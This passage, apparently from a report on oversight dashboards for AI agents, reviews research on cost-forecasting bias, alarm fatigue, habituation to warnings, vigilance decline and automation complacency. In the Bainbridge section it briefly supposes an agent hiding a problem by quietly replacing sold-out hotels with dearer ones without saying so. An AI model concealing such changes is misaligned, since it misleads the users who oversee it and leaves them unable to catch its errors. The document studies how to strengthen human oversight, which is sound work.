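Knowing about the bias did little to protect people from it. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a further analysis of the two groups that estimated cases found that 83% of students given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought most other participants had answered too low, yet most of these students had answered too low themselves. A small-print reminder that costs can grow quickly would probably tell users something they already believe, without improving their forecasts.

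It is less certain whether a better forecast changes what people do. Both of Lammers and colleagues' corrections increased support for social distancing, but supporting a policy is easier than following it. Banerjee and colleagues found that people with a larger bias reported taking fewer precautions, and Nikolov, Pape and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior*, found a similar link in a survey of seven US states. Both findings are correlations based on self-reports.

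### Linear and logarithmic charts

On a linear chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same amount, for example from 1 to 10 to 100, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found, in an experiment with 521 participants, that people continued linear trends precisely and with little bias.

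The results for complete charts are mixed. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), people underestimated growth most when the chart was linear and the epidemic was already well advanced. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that people made different errors with each scale. With the linear chart, about 90% of answers to simple questions about the data were correct, but around 40% of participants made errors when comparing how two curves would grow. The logarithmic chart helped with that comparison, but people misread its small tick marks as evenly spaced values and made numerical forecasts that were too high.

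A logarithmic scale looks like a poor choice for showing an allowance. On an axis from 1% to 100%, Joan's 45% would reach five-sixths of the full height, and she would reasonably think her allowance was nearly gone.

### Formats to try on a cost meter

Nobody appears to have tested any of these formats on agent costs. The evidence for them comes from epidemics and abstract number series.

| Format | Example | Evidence from other subjects |
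|---|---|---|
| Time until the allowance is gone | "Your allowance will probably run out at about 4:10" | Median estimates were correct or nearly so in Schonger and Sele |
| Doubling time | "Usage is doubling every 30 minutes" | Fewer people underestimated growth than with a daily rate in Schonger and Sele |
| A few spaced readings | "1:30, 6%. 2:00, 12%. 2:30, 24%" | Numbers did better than a graph in Banerjee and colleagues, and three readings did better than seven in Wagenaar and Timmers |
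| Forecast in steps | "48% by 3:00, 96% by 3:30" | Estimating in steps produced higher forecasts in Lammers and colleagues |
| Time per 1% | "1% of your allowance now lasts 50 seconds" | People judged falling series better in Timmers and Wagenaar |

The time until the allowance runs out is the most promising option. People had to estimate it in the experiments, but a dashboard can calculate it, so the user only has to decide whether, say, ten past four is too soon. The software's forecast has to account for each round using more tokens than the last. For example, suppose the 100-round job from the cost measurements has an allowance that exactly covers its 10.9 million tokens. After 50 rounds it has used 2.95 million, and the next round will use about 110,000. At that rate the remaining tokens would last another 72 rounds, but they will last only 50 because use per round keeps rising. Software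 that divides the remaining tokens by the current rate would therefore underestimate the growth, as users do.

A doubling time suits fewer jobs. It fairly describes usage when sub-agents keep starting more sub-agents. In a single agent's job, total usage grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, so each doubling takes longer than the one before, and "doubling every 30 minutes" would soon overstate the growth.

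### Missed bills and plain inattention

Most agent spending isn't exponential, which limits how much this bias can explain. Halfway through that 100-round job, a user who assumed the second half would use as many tokens as the first would expect a total of 5.9 million, a little over half the true figure. Extrapolating the same way from round 10, she would expect 1.9 million, less than a fifth of the true figure. These errors are serious, but checking again later corrects much of them. In the example where usage doubles every ten minutes, though, the meter still reads only 10% after half the time.

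People may be fairly good at judging this slower kind of acceleration. When Wagenaar and Timmers gave students three readings, the students' forecasts roughly matched a quadratic curve through those points. Those forecasts were far too low for an exponential series, but they would be about right for an agent working alone. The students weren't judging quadratic series, so somebody would have to test this directly.

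Even perfect judgment of exponential growth would not help a person foresee a sudden jump in cost, such as when a cache expires or a new batch of sub-agents starts, because earlier readings give no sign of it. Only a message when the jump happens, or a limit set beforehand, could help.

Researchers asked all the participants in these experiments to make a forecast, whereas Joan had gone back to work and wasn't making one. For an ordinary errand, inattention is therefore a likelier explanation of a missed bill than misjudged growth. But the two can combine, since someone who expects to have used 16% after an hour has no reason to look before then, even if the true figure will be 64%.

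A trial could test whether users overspend because they don't check their usage or because they misjudge how fast it will grow. Users would be randomly divided into three groups. During a job, one group would get no message, another would get a message showing current usage, and the third would get the same message plus the time when the allowance would run out. If people mainly fail to check, the plain message should prevent most of the overspending. Any further improvement from adding the time would show how much users needed help with forecasting, and it should be largest in jobs where sub-agents multiply.

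## Studies of alarms and warnings that people stop heeding

A message about a sudden jump in cost helps Joan only if she still reads such messages when it arrives, which depends partly on how many earlier ones turned out not to matter. Hospitals and browser makers have dealt with this problem for decades and have measured it in nurses at work and in ordinary people on their own computers.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

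Suppose a system checks 1,000 of an agent's actions, of which 5 are harmful. It raises an alarm for 90% of the harmful actions and, wrongly, for 5% of the harmless ones:

real alarms = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alarms = 995 × 0.05 = 49.75

About 54 alarms sound, but only 4 or 5 of them, or one in twelve, are real. The detector is still fairly good, as it classifies 95% of all actions correctly. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are 199 harmless actions for every harmful one.

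When an agent is safer, a larger share of the alarms are false. If only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, only one in 56 of the same detector's alarms is real. In the original example, half of the alarms would be real if the detector flagged 0.45% of harmless actions instead of 5%.

Most detectors give each action a score and sound the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A designer who can't improve the detector can still move the threshold, which trades misses against false alarms. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

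| Setting | Harmful actions flagged (of 5) | Harmless actions flagged (of 995) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, flags only clear cases | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Middle | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Sensitive, flags anything doubtful | 4.9 | 149 | 3% |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one adds about 27 false alarms for each extra harmful action flagged, and moving from middle to sensitive adds nearly 250. A company that fears blame for a missed harm may still choose the sensitive setting, since its users spend the time on the false alarms. But false alarms also use up people's attention, and evidence from hospitals shows how much.

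### What happened in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days, more than 2.5 million in all. Most were silent text messages, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms of six kinds that warn of a dangerous heart rhythm, and 88.8% were false. Nobody checked the other alarms this way, so that figure doesn't cover all the audible alarms.

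Many of the true alarms were no more useful than the false ones. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous, fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Joan's fare alert was also correct, since the fare had gone up by $140, but if she was going to buy the tickets anyway, there was nothing for her to do.

Some of the noise came from the hospital's alarm settings. The manufacturer's default for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can last for years, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to a beep, so patients who had the condition constantly set off repeated alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding this alarm only when the irregular rhythm starts or stops. Similarly, a cost alert should appear once, when the agent passes 80% of the allowance, not at every step after that.

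Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. Drew and colleagues describe a much-publicised case from 2010 in which a monitor repeatedly sounded an alarm for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarm.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed patients' rooms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms. Nurses took longer to respond when they had heard more useless alarms in the previous two hours. On regular wards, 99% of the alarms needed no action, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015). The link between useless alarms and slow responses is only a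 correlation, since nurses may respond slowly to a child who sets off alarms all morning because they have just checked the child and know the child is well.

The same group later filmed 38 nurses for more than 500 hours. The average response took over ten minutes, according to PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reported that only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. But when the monitor signalled a lethal heart rhythm, nurses came in 1.2 minutes. They were still listening and sorting the alarms by how serious they sounded.

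Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would triple them in eight hours if the increases compound. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that the nurses who responded fastest included those with less than a year's experience and those who had already answered an alarm that needed action. The researchers concluded that years of useless alarms may slow nurses more than a recent burst does. That would explain why new nurses were quicker, although they may also just be more cautious.

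Hospitals have had some success reducing alarm fatigue, mostly when they combined several measures. A 2026 review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cites a study in which alarm fatigue and false alarms both fell after nurses learned to manage alarms and adjust the settings for each patient. By contrast, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a unit that switched off ten kinds of alarm, added a ten-second delay to another and gave nurses standard training. These changes weren't enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

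Written guidance had a modest effect. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses dealt properly with 39% of alarms before they received a manual and 47% afterwards. The evidence for all these measures is thin. Another 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025 and names no randomised trial among their designs.

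### Compliance and reliance

In the early 2000s the psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with an alarm system, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance on it, which means not acting when the alarm is silent. Joan complies when she opens the fare alert, and she relies on the system when she goes back to work because her phone hasn't buzzed.

People may stop responding to alarms (compliance) but still assume that all is well when no alarm sounds (reliance), or the reverse. Someone who has had fifty false alarms may ignore the next one, while someone whose system missed a bad booking may start checking every booking herself. A designer who counts only how many alerts people open measures compliance but not reliance, and so won't learn whether people fail to look when no alarm sounds.

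Experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in 2007 found that false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses affected only reliance. In theory, false alarms should damage only compliance. One likely reason for their wider effect is that people notice every false alarm but may never learn of a miss, so false alarms do more to shape their opinion of the whole system.

How often people respond to an alarm depends closely on how reliable it is. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were real, depending on the group. About nine in ten participants answered alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real, so most people in the 25% group ignored about three in four. Psychologists call this probability matching.

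If Joan behaved in the same way, the best setting in the threshold table would change. The sensitive setting flags the most harmful actions, 4.9 of the 5, but it would prevent the fewest because she would answer only 3% of its alarms. On average, she would stop 0.16 harmful actions at the sensitive setting, 0.37 at the middle one and 0.69 at the strict one. The exact figures are guesswork, since the alarms in the experiment were real far more often than Joan's. But the strict setting beats the sensitive one whenever people answer its alarms more than 1.6 times as often, a modest requirement given that its alarms are seven times as likely to be real.

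Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies in 2007 and found that people do worse with an automated aid than without one when it is right less than about 70% of the time. This figure can mislead designers when harms are rare. The detector in the opening example judges about 95% of actions correctly, well above 70%, but eleven of its twelve alarms are false. For rare harms, the share of alarms that are real is a much better guide to what the user will experience.

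### Browser warnings in everyday use

Browser warnings are closer to Joan's situation, because ordinary people see them while trying to do something else. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. These users had agreed to share this data. The table shows how often people clicked through to the site.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
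|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These results are much better than earlier laboratory studies suggested. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said that being in the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

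People heeded the first two warnings most, and those were nearly always right. They ignored the identity warning more, which often appears because a site's owner set up the site incorrectly. This fits the laboratory finding that people respond more to more reliable warnings, though these warnings also differed in other ways.

Users clicked through 70.2% of warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox, partly because Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of somebody who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. For the same behavior, Chrome records nine click-throughs in ten warnings and Firefox records one in two. An "always allow" option has a similar effect on an agent's approval prompts. It removes requests that the user would have approved anyway, so the refusal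 rate rises without users becoming more careful.

Of the people who clicked through Chrome's identity warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took 3.5 seconds. People clicked through the most common version of the warning fastest and at the highest rate, 82%, compared with 57% for a version that appeared less than a third as often. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue.

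Two popular remedies, extra clicks and links to more information, did little. Chrome required two clicks to bypass its malware warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome users bypassed the warning more often. People may decide once and then click as many times as they need to. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link for only 1.6% of identity warnings, so any fact that matters to the decision has to be on the main screen.

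Technical skill didn't make people more careful. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through Firefox's warning about fake sites 35% of the time, compared with 9% for Windows users. Linux doesn't protect people from typing a password into a fake site, so these users were not safer. They may have trusted their own judgment more.

### How habituation develops

Click counts can't show whether people looked at a warning and dismissed it or never took it in, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. Fifteen students spent half an hour a day in a scanner for five consecutive days, viewing each of 40 security warnings four times a day. Responses in brain areas that process images weakened with each repetition. The students' eyes also moved around the screen less, resting on an average of 9.1 points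 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

The researchers describe this decline in attention, called habituation, as automatic. The brain compares what it sees with a stored picture and, if the two match, puts less effort into looking. Attention partly recovered overnight, but never enough to make up for the decline, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery.

Vance and colleagues then tested what people do on their own phones. For three weeks, 102 students chose apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built, and saw about five permission screens per weekday. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on the list. At the start, they rejected 87% of these apps. After three weeks, students whose permission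 screen always looked the same rejected 55%.

Five screens a day is not many. An agent booking a trip could easily show Joan that many, on top of everything else on her phone. Vance and colleagues cite a study of 40,000 Android users who received nearly 26 notifications a day.

### Remedies, and how long they lasted

Other students in the same trial saw a screen that kept switching among 16 designs, some of them animated. They still rejected 76% of the forbidden apps after three weeks. The changing designs slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and their effect over several months is unknown. They could also make payments riskier, because a user who expects the approval screen to look different every time will find it harder to notice a fake one.

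**Delays.** In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) sent people to a games website that seemed to need extra software. The installation window named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. With an ordinary window, 61% installed the fake software and 63% the genuine software, so the name made almost no difference. In another version, a yellow highlight spread to the publisher's name when the user moved the mouse towards "install", and the button didn't work for five seconds. Only 31% then installed the fake software, while 60% still installed the genuine software, so the pause had helped people tell the two apart rather than just making them more reluctant to install.

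A longer delay of ten seconds worked no better in a second experiment, in which windows asked for access to files. It discouraged people from granting harmless requests about as much as dangerous ones. The groups were small, with fewer than 40 people each.

**Forced attention to the key field.** Some participants had to retype the publisher's name or sweep the mouse across it before they could go on, which made them handle the one piece of information that mattered. For Joan's payment, that might mean typing the total, $1,312, before the agent could pay.

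To test which designs still work after repetition, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people dismiss the same window repeatedly for two and a half minutes. Then a previously useless line of text changed to say that pressing "no" would end the study early. Only 14% of people with an ordinary window pressed "no" the first time the new text appeared, compared with 59% with the highlight and delay and nearly three-quarters with retyping. A bright yellow background had worked well on people who saw it once, but after this repetition it did no better than the ordinary window.

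That experiment tested everyone after heavy repetition, so it couldn't show how much repetition had weakened each design. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by the same group (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues), added conditions with little repetition. With an ordinary window, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third after more repetition. Some of the attention-getting designs also drew fewer responses, but the two that made people interact with the changing text did not.

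| Remedy | Result | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Changing appearance | 76% of forbidden apps rejected, against 55% with a fixed screen | Three weeks |
| Bright background | Helped on first sight, no better than an ordinary window after repetition | Minutes |
| Highlight with a five-second delay | Halved installations of the fake; 59% noticed a change after repetition, against 14% | Minutes |
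| Interacting with the key text | No loss from more repetition | Minutes |

The evidence for the design that looks most durable therefore covers only minutes of use. That design is also the most annoying. Sweeping the mouse across the text took people a median of 37 seconds the first time and still added three or four seconds once they had learned how. Retyping took even longer. A designer could reasonably ask for this when an agent is about to spend $1,312, but people who had to do it for every calendar entry would look for a way to turn it off.

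### Is it rational to ignore mostly false alarms?

Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable. Checking one is worthwhile when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds the loss from checking. On the children's wards in Philadelphia, one alarm in 235 needed action. If every check took a minute, a nurse would spend almost four hours checking for each alarm that needed action, while her other patients waited. Responding quickly to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and slowly to the rest is a sensible way to cope with a bad system. Akhawe and Felt likewise accept that clicking through a false warning can be safe and rational.

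The argument is weaker for Joan. If one in twelve of her agent's alarms is real and each takes 30 seconds to check, she spends six minutes for each real problem she finds. That time is well spent if the problem is a wrong booking for $1,312, but poorly spent if it is a calendar entry she can move back.

It also assumes that people choose which alarms to ignore, as the nurses did, but habituation reduces attention before people make any choice. In the app-store trial, 37% of the permission screens contained a forbidden request, so many of the alarms were real, and students could have spotted the request by reading a short list. They still let more and more of these requests through. Nothing bad happened when they did, so in that sense they were learning that reading was a waste of time.

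When harm is rare, people learn from experience to ignore warnings. If one action in 200 is harmful, a person who approves 100 actions without reading them has a 61% chance of coming to no harm. If she does come to no harm, she will probably conclude that she was right not to read, and approve the next hundred the same way. So even where ignoring alarms is reasonable, it leaves people unprotected against the real ones. Only the designer can fix this, by sending fewer useless alarms.

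### From nurses to nonexperts

The arithmetic of rare events applies to everyone, and people very probably respond less to signals that rarely matter, whatever the setting. The size of the effect in nurses doesn't carry over to Joan, because they hear hundreds of alarms a shift for years and she may get five prompts in an afternoon. New nurses respond quickly, which suggests that she would start out attentive, but the app-store trial suggests that she could lose much of that attention within weeks.

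Nurses also have advantages that Joan lacks. Their monitors use different sounds for different levels of danger, and they learn in training which kinds of alarm are usually false. They can also look at the patient to check whether the monitor is right, while Joan often has only the agent's own account of what it is about to do. If all her agent's alerts arrive with the same buzz, she can't tell from the sound which are urgent and may treat them all alike. Nurses could respond to a lethal rhythm in 1.2 minutes and to the other alarms in ten because they could tell them apart. A dashboard for nonexperts therefore has to do more of the sorting, by keeping one distinct signal for actions that cost a lot or can't be undone and leaving minor news for the final report.

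The browser and app-store studies are a better guide to how nonexperts behave than the hospital studies. About three-quarters of the people in the fake-publisher experiment had no knowledge of programming, and their most common occupations were "student" and "unemployed". But a browser warning blocks a page that the user wants to see at that moment, which gives her a reason to click through. An agent's prompt often appears while she is doing something else. She may be less impatient to get past it, or she may approve it with even less thought so she can get back to work. We can only find out which from trials with agents.

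## Experiments on watching automation that usually works

As Joan's agent improves, fewer of its actions need her attention. Hours can pass before one does, and then she has to spot it. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, mostly with radar, aircraft and factories in mind. Many of the people they tested were students or other adults with no special training, so they resemble ordinary users more than those settings suggest. But they had been asked to watch a screen, while Joan has other work to do.

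### Attention on a long watch

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators became less watchful. He had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours. Its pointer moved in regular steps, and they had to report an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, a pattern psychologists call vigilance decline.

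*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or news of how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's participants. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also helped a great deal. A line on Joan's dashboard asking her to monitor the agent carefully is therefore unlikely to help. A short interruption might do more, if it is rare enough that she doesn't get used to it, as people do with repeated alarms.

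Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, want more evidence before they report one, or stop paying attention for a while. According to the review, this last possibility is hard to detect in the data because people who aren't paying attention report neither real signals nor false ones. A clearer display could help people who can't make out the signal, but it won't regain the attention of those who have stopped looking.

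### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied Mackworth's result to factories and cockpits. Designers automate a job because a computer does it better than a person, then ask the person to check the computer's work. But even a highly motivated person can't keep monitoring a system for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The system therefore needs an automatic alarm, which leaves nobody to notice if the alarm fails.

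People also find it hard to take over from automation. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If Joan's agent gives up on the hotel search at six o'clock, she doesn't know which hotels were full or why it rejected the cheap one near the station, so she may have to start again.

Two of Bainbridge's other observations apply to dashboards almost unchanged. First, an automatic system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so it ought to fail obviously. An agent hides a problem in much the same way if it replaces each sold-out hotel with a slightly more expensive one and doesn't mention it. Second, the old practice of making operators keep a log to force them to pay attention fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A checkbox for Joan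 to confirm that she has reviewed the trace would have the same weakness.

Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and other people's studies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents and adds that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. This loss seems more worrying for professionals than for Joan, who has booked her own holidays for twenty years. However, someone who had always delegated booking might not know the normal fare to Lisbon.

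### A flight simulator with an unreliable monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), published ten years after Bainbridge's paper, is the starting point for most later work on the subject. It reports two experiments, which tested 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first experiment in more detail, with 24 participants.

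Participants did three jobs at once on a single screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four meters that showed temperatures and pressures. When a meter's pointer drifted out of range, a computer usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

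The meters malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. In the constant group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of the participants and 9 for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

The variable group soon learned to catch more than 80% of what the computer missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The averages usually quoted for the 1993 paper are 82% and 33%. Both groups had done equally well when they looked after the meters themselves, so the constant group wasn't less able. The 1993 paper reports that the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant group then improved but didn't catch up with the variable group.

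People in the constant group did no better when the computer missed seven malfunctions per block than when it missed two. The computer's consistency seems to have made them stop looking, more than its accuracy did. The researchers borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same way reinforces that view. If Joan's agent handles its first few errands without trouble, she may form an opinion of it that she never revises.

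In the other experiment in the 1993 paper, participants only had to watch the meters. They caught malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the computer was. The misses in the main experiment therefore depended on participants having other tasks to do. Agent users will usually be in the same position, because people use agents to free themselves for other things.

The simulated computer failed at least once every five minutes, far more often than any agent Joan would keep using. Parasuraman and his co-authors suspected that complacency could also harm performance when automation is at least 99% reliable, but they didn't test this.

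### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They define complacency by how people direct their attention, not as a kind of laziness, and find it mainly where manual tasks compete with the automated one. Joan attends to her own work because it suffers visibly as soon as she neglects it, while the agent's work usually doesn't. Researchers have since observed the same competition when people follow a web agent while doing something else.

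Automation bias is a different failure, in which people follow an automated aid instead of weighing other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight. Some had an aid that was usually right, alongside instruments that were always right. These students responded to 59% of the events that the aid failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without an aid. They followed the aid's recommendations about 65% of the time when the instruments contradicted them.

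Joan is complacent if she never reads the part of the final report about her dental appointment. She shows automation bias if she approves a hotel because the agent calls it central, even though the map beside the booking shows it near the airport. An alert might get her to open the report, but it wouldn't make her trust the map over the agent. Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two problems as overlapping, because a person can also have the contradicting evidence on the screen but give it too little attention to notice the conflict.

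According to the review, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't fix this. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either, but the kind of training may matter. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants ran a simulated process plant, and those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. This small study suggests that people learn something from experiencing a failure that they don't learn from a warning.

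Recent work with coding agents adds a failure that neither term quite covers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They were attentive enough to test the code and look over the results, but they left out the check that would have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the results of the checks they did run. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others. Joan could likewise open every entry in the trace and check that each page had loaded, without comparing the hotel's dates with the flight dates. A company that judged care by how often users open the trace would count her as a careful user.

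### When the thing to find is rare

Joan's trace and report stay on the screen until she closes them, whereas a double step on Mackworth's dial was gone in a moment, so her task is more like searching an X-ray. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between watching for passing signals and examining an image that remains. People miss rare things in both tasks, and psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect when it happens in searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

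Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Professional radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliably smaller shift than novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure is probably below 1.8, but the effect is too consistent to be an artefact of publication bias.

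The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Joan may likewise come to expect no problems if a dashboard puts a green tick beside each completed step.

It isn't obvious that the shift is a mistake. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of such decisions, gives a rule for someone who wants to lose as little as possible on average. She should reject an action when the evidence before her is at least this many times likelier for a harmful action than for a harmless one:

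(harmless actions ÷ harmful actions) × (cost of a needless rejection ÷ cost of a missed harm)

With 5 harmful actions in 1,000, as in the earlier alarm example, the first ratio is 199. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is also 199, and Joan should approve nearly everything. If a needless rejection costs her $10 of time and a missed error costs her the $1,312 for the flights, the threshold falls to 199 × 10 ÷ 1,312, or about 1.5, and fairly weak evidence of a problem is enough to justify rejecting an action. A high threshold suits small actions, but people who have approved hundreds of them in a row may also apply it to a large payment.

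Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer an explanation that depends less on strategy. They had 60 people from the general population search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This doesn't fit neatly with Caruso and colleagues' results, because someone who isn't paying attention should also get worse at telling targets from other things. Both explanations may be partly right, but nobody has settled how many of the misses each accounts for.

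### Is complacency only sensible sampling?

In 2000 Neville Moray, who studied how people divide their attention among instruments, and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a failure doesn't prove that somebody was complacent, since even a perfect watcher with several things to look at will sometimes be looking elsewhere. They said the word should apply only to a person who looks less often than the best possible schedule would require.

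A simple model shows how such a schedule works. Suppose each look costs Joan c, the agent goes wrong λ times an hour, and a fault costs her k for every hour it goes unnoticed. If she looks every T hours, the average fault lasts for T/2 hours before she sees it, so the whole arrangement costs her:

c/T + λkT/2 per hour

This is lowest when T = √(2c/λk). If a look costs 50 cents of her time, the agent goes wrong once in 50 hours and an unnoticed fault costs $30 an hour, she should look every 77 minutes. If the agent becomes four times as reliable, she should look about every two and a half hours. The average fault then goes unnoticed for twice as long, and an observer might call her complacent, but faults cost her half as much overall.

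The model works for harm that builds up over time, such as a wasteful search that gradually uses up her allowance. A wrong payment does its damage at once, so only a checkpoint or a cap can prevent it, however often she looks.

The flight simulator results partly support both sides. Participants were following instructions when they concentrated on the joystick and the fuel. But the computer missed an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block in both the constant and variable groups, so checking the meters should have been equally useful on average. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions per block should have looked more often than people whose computer missed two, but they caught no larger a share. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that the variable group monitored better without doing measurably worse on the other two tasks, so the constant group apparently had spare attention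 that it didn't use on the meters.

The results fit complacency better than efficient monitoring, and mind-wandering would be even harder to explain as a deliberate checking schedule. One could still argue that unpredictable reliability is itself a reason to check more often. The subgroups were also tiny, presumably six people each, so a modest decline in performance on the other tasks would be easy to miss.

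The underlying problem is that the researchers recorded which malfunctions people caught but not where they were looking. Bahner and colleagues came closer in their process plant by recording which readings participants opened before accepting the aid's diagnosis. Participants opened fewer readings than they needed to verify it. But that comparison treats complete verification as the right amount, and Moray argues that its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits.

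An agent dashboard could supply better data, because the software can log every time a user opens the trace. Researchers would randomly vary how often the agent fails, how much harm a failure does and how much effort a look takes, and tell users all three. Under the model, a user who samples sensibly looks twice as often when failures become four times as harmful, and keeps to the same interval after thirty successes in a row if she knows the failure rate hasn't changed. A complacent user would look less and less as the successes mounted up, however harmful a failure would be. Knowing which kind of user they have would help designers, because sensible samplers will look twice as often if a look takes a quarter of the effort, whereas complacent users probably need something to interrupt them.

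### Remedies

**Handing the task back.** In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used the same simulator for three half-hour sessions and gave some participants manual control of the meters for ten minutes in the middle. When the computer took over again, those participants caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never had control. The 1992 report found no lasting drop in performance when people switched between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the effect on a computer, describes it as well understood empirically. Joan may not welcome this approach, because an agent that asked her to choose one of the hotels herself would return some of the work she wanted to hand off.

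**Varying reliability.** The difference between 33% and 82% is the largest effect in this literature, but designers can't use it directly because nobody wants an agent that is sometimes worse. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since the operator will then stop trusting it. She cites a study by Ephrath in which people made all the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

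**Planted test failures.** Airport scanners in many countries insert fictitious weapons into pictures of passengers' bags, and a message tells screeners at once when they have found one. This makes weapons seem more common without making the scanner less reliable. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on students who searched for a letter T or O among similar shapes. They mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary trials and varied how many of the planted targets were Ts rather than Os. The table gives the improvement in finding each letter on ordinary trials as d, the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

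| Share of planted targets that matched the letter | Improvement (d) |
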